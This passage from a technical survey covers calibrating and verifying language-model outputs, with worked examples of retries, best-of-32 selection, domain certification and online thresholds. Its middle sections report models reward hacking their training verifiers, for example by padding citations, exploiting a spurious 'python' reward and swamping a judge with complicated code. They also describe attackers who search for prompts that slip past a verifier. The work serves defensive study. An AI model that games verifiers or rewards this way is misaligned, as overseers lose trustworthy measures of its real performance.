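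The method relies on two kinds of independence, one of which is between votes. Copies of the same checker can vote independently on a particular response, but some bad responses are more convincing than others, and the convincing ones survive. Allowing for this greatly raises the estimated cost of very low failure rates. Using an average approval rate, Watts and Sokol estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion on the mathematics task would cost about 50 times as much as using no checkers. Using separate rates for different responses, they estimate 109 times as much.

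Neither estimate can support a figure like one in a trillion, because both use only 100 sampled responses. A bad response that appears once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of not appearing in such a sample. Adding more checkers won't remove it if they nearly always approve it.

The other kind of independence is between retries. The formula gives every new response the same chance b of being bad. This is reasonable in the experiments, because each one repeats a single prompt, but it fails for a mix of easy and hard questions. If every question in the earlier example had a fresh 20% chance of a wrong answer at each attempt, the selective error would stay at 7.3% however many retries the system allowed. If the generator always gets 200 of the questions wrong, no good output exists for them, so the condition in the proof fails too.

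Voting delays the rise in selective error in that case. When four approvals out of six are required, the selective error is 1.7% after one attempt, 10% after eight, and 20% with no limit on attempts. Checking and regenerating therefore suits prompts that the generator often answers well, and a system that handles other prompts needs to stop after a few attempts.

### Picking the best of many answers

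A system can also generate many answers at once and keep the one with the best score. This can make a calibrated score invalid because the candidates are usually answers to the same question, not independent draws from the calibration population. If they were independent draws, the selection would give no information about whether the answer was right beyond the score itself, and the score would stay calibrated.

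Suppose a generator always gives correct, top-scoring answers to 900 easy questions. On 100 hard questions, each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a wrong answer that also gets the top score, and its other answers score low. With one answer per question, about 2 of 902 top-scoring answers are wrong, or 0.2%. If the generator writes 32 answers per question and only the highest-scoring one is kept, about 48 of the hard questions end up with a wrong, top-scoring answer, and about 5% of the top-scoring answers kept are wrong.

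Balaji measured this effect with two models on GSM8K problems that the verifiers had not seen. The thresholds came from ordinary answers, and Balaji applied them to the best-scoring of up to 32. The table gives the error rate among accepted answers, divided by the target:

| Model | Verifier | One answer | Best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 |
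| Qwen3.5-4B | Token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For the probe on Qwen3-4B, the error rate rose from 9% to 15%, against a target of about 10%. These figures are rough because the procedure issued a certificate for only 3% to 14% of the random calibration sets. The low certification rate also hid the problem, because the procedure accepted no answers in most trials. The error rate among accepted answers therefore exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all trials, below the permitted 10%.

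The sign that a score has stopped being valid is a gap between the score and the accuracy of the selected answers as the number of candidates grows. With Qwen3-4B and the probe, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 3.3 percentage points lower at 32. With Qwen3.5-4B and the probe, the strongest verifier in the test, accuracy rose by 7.7 points. These figures are very uncertain, but a designer can plot accuracy against the number of candidates for their own system with a few hundred labelled problems.

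One repair is to calibrate on answers that the system has selected in the same way. This restores the guarantee but can reduce coverage. With the best of 32 answers, coverage fell to 0.5% or less for three of the four pairs in the table. For the fourth pair, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it rose from 9% to 22% because selection had reduced that model's error rate to 12%, below its target of 16%.

Recalibration can correct the reported probability without improving the choice of answer. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, point out that any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same answer ranked first. Improving the choice requires a verifier that ranks answers differently.

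Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the general problem in 2023 as reward-model overoptimization. When a system optimises against a fixed learned reward model, the model's score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced this with short computer programs. Their learned verifier used only a program's length and which instructions it contained, while their exact verifier ran the program. Selecting with the exact verifier raised real quality from 0.079 with one candidate to 0.831 with 2,048. With the learned verifier, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048.

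A weak verifier doesn't always make quality decline. In a simple model where real quality and the verifier's score follow bell curves with correlation ρ, Reddy M and Karmakar prove that selecting by score achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect verifier. In that model, quality rises more slowly but never falls. Quality falls only if some of the highest-scoring outputs are unusually bad, and such outputs are easy to produce when the verifier never runs the program.

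### Training against the verifier

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure repeatedly, because each training step makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to cite the features that determined a decision, while an exact verifier measured the true score of every attempt. One training verifier checked only recall, meaning whether the model cited the relevant features, and ignored any irrelevant ones it added. The model learned to cite an average of 7.4 features instead of 6.1. Its score from the training verifier reached 0.974, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871.

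The damage a verifier's flaw does depends on whether the model learns to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python". Training against it reduced the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another experiment, a language model judged mathematics answers as right or wrong, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that wrongly passed answers of certain lengths. The models exploited this most when the favoured length was about 300, close to the length they would have settled on anyway.

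A designer can't infer from a verifier's error rate alone that training against it will fail. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests passed some wrong programs. The share of reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the models still improved.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more direct sign. At regular intervals, it measures the share of rubric criteria newly credited by the training verifier that a panel of stronger verifiers rejects. If that share rises, a larger share of the apparent progress comes from the training verifier's mistakes.

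The repair is usually a better verifier. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to overwhelm a language model judge with complicated code, and adding a check on style stopped it. Reddy M and Karmakar kept refitting a learned verifier during training, using results from running 10% of the programs. Real performance fell by 90% with a fixed verifier, and refitting made final performance about six times as high as that. They had also specified an alarm for detecting drift, but it failed its first test, which is a reason to keep collecting labels even when no alarm goes off.

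Anyone who reports a verifier's scores should avoid training the generator against that verifier where possible. If the generator has already been trained against it, they need fresh labels on the trained generator's outputs and should expect the old score to be too favourable.

### Deliberate attack

Exchangeability fails under attack because the attacker chooses prompts for the mistakes they cause instead of drawing them at random from the calibration population. In the earlier example, 60 of the 820 accepted answers were wrong. An attacker who finds a prompt that leads to one of those 60 can send it repeatedly, and every answer they get will be wrong. Adding known attacks to the calibration set helps against those attacks but not against new ones.

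Average scores are a poor way to detect an attack, since a few requests may be enough to do harm. Better signs are many small variations on one prompt from the same account, and outputs that pass the usual verifier but fail a different kind of check. A verifier that reports scores gives an attacker more information than a pass/fail gate does, because the attacker can see whether each change to the prompt raised the score. Where attacks are likely, the designer can show exact scores only to trusted users.

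Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a limit that holds for every possible prompt. It applies to systems with a narrow purpose, such as a health chatbot, which someone might try to use for tax fraud. Their algorithm, VALID, uses a small second language model, the guide, which is trained only on text from the intended subject and never sees the user's prompt.

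1. The generator writes a response y to the prompt x. Let L(y|x) be the probability that it writes exactly this response.
2. The guide computes G(y), the probability that it would write the same text with no prompt.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the response's length in tokens and k is a setting, VALID releases the response.
4. Otherwise the generator tries again, up to T times in total, after which VALID abstains.

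For any prompt x, the probability that the whole system outputs y is then at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y).

At each attempt, the chance of writing and releasing y is L(y|x) if y meets the condition in step 3, and 0 otherwise. Either way, this is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so adding up T attempts proves the bound. Changing the prompt can't raise the bound, because the prompt doesn't appear in it.

Suppose k is 3, which lets the generator give each token up to eight times the guide's probability on average. If the guide gives the tokens of a 20-token reply about tax fraud an average probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰, and the bound for a single attempt is about 10⁻²². For a reply about health with an average of 0.2, the bound is above 1, so it imposes no limit.

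The bound covers one exact wording, but an unwanted message may be worded in an enormous number of ways. Emde and colleagues can't list them all, so they take the highest bound over a finite set of off-topic texts. They suggest that a system with 10 requests a second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to keep unwanted responses from a list to about one a year. That works for a single response, but if the list has 1,000 responses, each with that bound, the total could be about 300 a year.

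VALID also requires the generator's token probabilities and a guide that assigns low probability to unwanted text. It limits the subject of the outputs but not their correctness. The guide scores a response without the prompt, so it gives "Once a year" the same score whether the question is about filing tax returns, where the answer is fine, or taking showers, where it is terrible. The guide also distinguishes poorly between a statement and its opposite, so a wrong dose in fluent medical language may well pass.

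Tighter bounds make VALID reject more good answers. Emde and colleagues tested it on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter generator and a 184-million-parameter guide. With a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every text in their off-topic set, VALID rejected 15% of good medical texts. The generator's score on the PubMedQA benchmark, counting only right answers that VALID would release, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%.

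### Collecting labels for a repair

Most repairs need new labels, and the easiest labels to get are misleading because users usually report mistakes only in outputs they receive. In the example of 1,000 answers, labels on the 820 released answers would show an error rate of 7.3%, although the generator gets 20% of all answers wrong. They would not include the 40 correct answers that the verifier flagged, so nobody could tell from them whether the threshold had become too strict.

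If the release decision depends only on the score, these labels still give the correct error rate at each score below the threshold. They don't if people also use their own judgement, because an editor who approves the flagged answers that look sound will release better answers than they hold back, even among answers with the same score.

The designer should therefore label a random sample that includes rejected outputs. The sampling rates can differ, as long as the designer records them and gives each label a weight of 1/q, where q was the output's chance of being labelled. Suppose the designer labels 10% of the passed answers and 50% of the flagged ones:

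| Group | Chance of a label | Wrong, labelled | Right, labelled | Wrong, weighted | Right, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 0.1 | 6 | 76 | 60 | 760 |
| Flagged | 0.5 | 70 | 20 | 140 | 40 |

Of the 172 labelled answers, 76 are wrong, which gives an unweighted error rate of 44%. The weighted counts recover the true rate of 20%, or 200 out of 1,000. Every output needs some chance of being labelled, because no weight can make up for a group that never appears in the sample. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, since a single wrong answer with q = 0.01 counts as 100.

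The sample should consist of the outputs the system selects. If the system retries or picks the best of 32 candidates, the designer should label the final output and record how many candidates there were. The designer can then refit the calibration curve with the weighted labels, and must decide how old a label can be and still be included. Older labels reduce random error, but they may come from a generator or a set of questions that is no longer in use.

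### Moving the thresholds as labels arrive

In a system that runs continuously, a program can adjust the thresholds after every label. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the two-threshold algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues to several verifiers. For each response, the program picks one verifier at random, favouring those that have been accurate and used few resources so far. It then uses that verifier's thresholds to accept the response, reject it or send it to a more resource-intensive check.

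The thresholds move as they do in the original algorithm. To keep the miss rate near its target α, the upper threshold τ rises after a miss and falls slightly after each wrong response it keeps out. The steps are proportional to η/q, where η is the step size and q is the chance that the program checks the response.

The guarantee makes no assumption about where the responses come from. A confidence score lies between 0 and 1, so once τ is above 1 the program accepts nothing and τ can only fall. Once τ is below 0, it can only rise. The threshold therefore stays within a fixed range, which means that its upward and downward steps must nearly cancel over time. They cancel only if the share of wrong responses above the threshold is close to α. For a single verifier that has handled N wrong responses, the miss rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most α plus

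(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 log(4/δ)/(Nq)) + log(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where q is now the smallest chance of a check. The first term covers the threshold's net movement, and the other two cover the luck of which responses the program checks.

Using several verifiers increases this margin, because each has its own thresholds and learns only from its own responses. With η = 0.01, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the margin after 1,000 wrong responses is 0.43 for one verifier, as given earlier, and about 0.72 for two that share the responses equally. With a target of 20%, the guarantee for two verifiers allows a miss rate of up to 92%.

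Hajihashemi and Shen's experiments turned out much better than that. They used GPT-4o-mini's answers to 400 MATH problems, with five answers to each, and changed the difficulty partway through. Both targets were 20%:

| Method | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Problems solved | Average checking cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller verifier alone | 77% | 8% | 67.8% | 0.37 |
| Larger verifier alone | 58% | 8% | 69.8% | 0.34 |
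| Both, with the new method | 16% | 19% | 73.3% | 0.31 |

A cost of 1 equals one expensive check. The program also adapted to the change in difficulty, using the smaller verifier 55% of the time on easy problems and 19% of the time on hard ones.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using two verifiers, because the new method also combines each verifier's score with the share of the generator's other answers that agree with the one being scored, and refits that combination as labels arrive. These changes probably helped a lot, since the verifiers alone gave even wrong answers an average confidence of about 0.83. The two single verifiers used the same kind of threshold update, with a similar long-run guarantee, and still missed their targets by a wide margin. A designer should therefore measure the error rates during use instead of relying on the proof.

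The thresholds control the miss rate and false alarm rate but not selective error, so a user who needs to limit selective error has to track it separately using the weighted labels.
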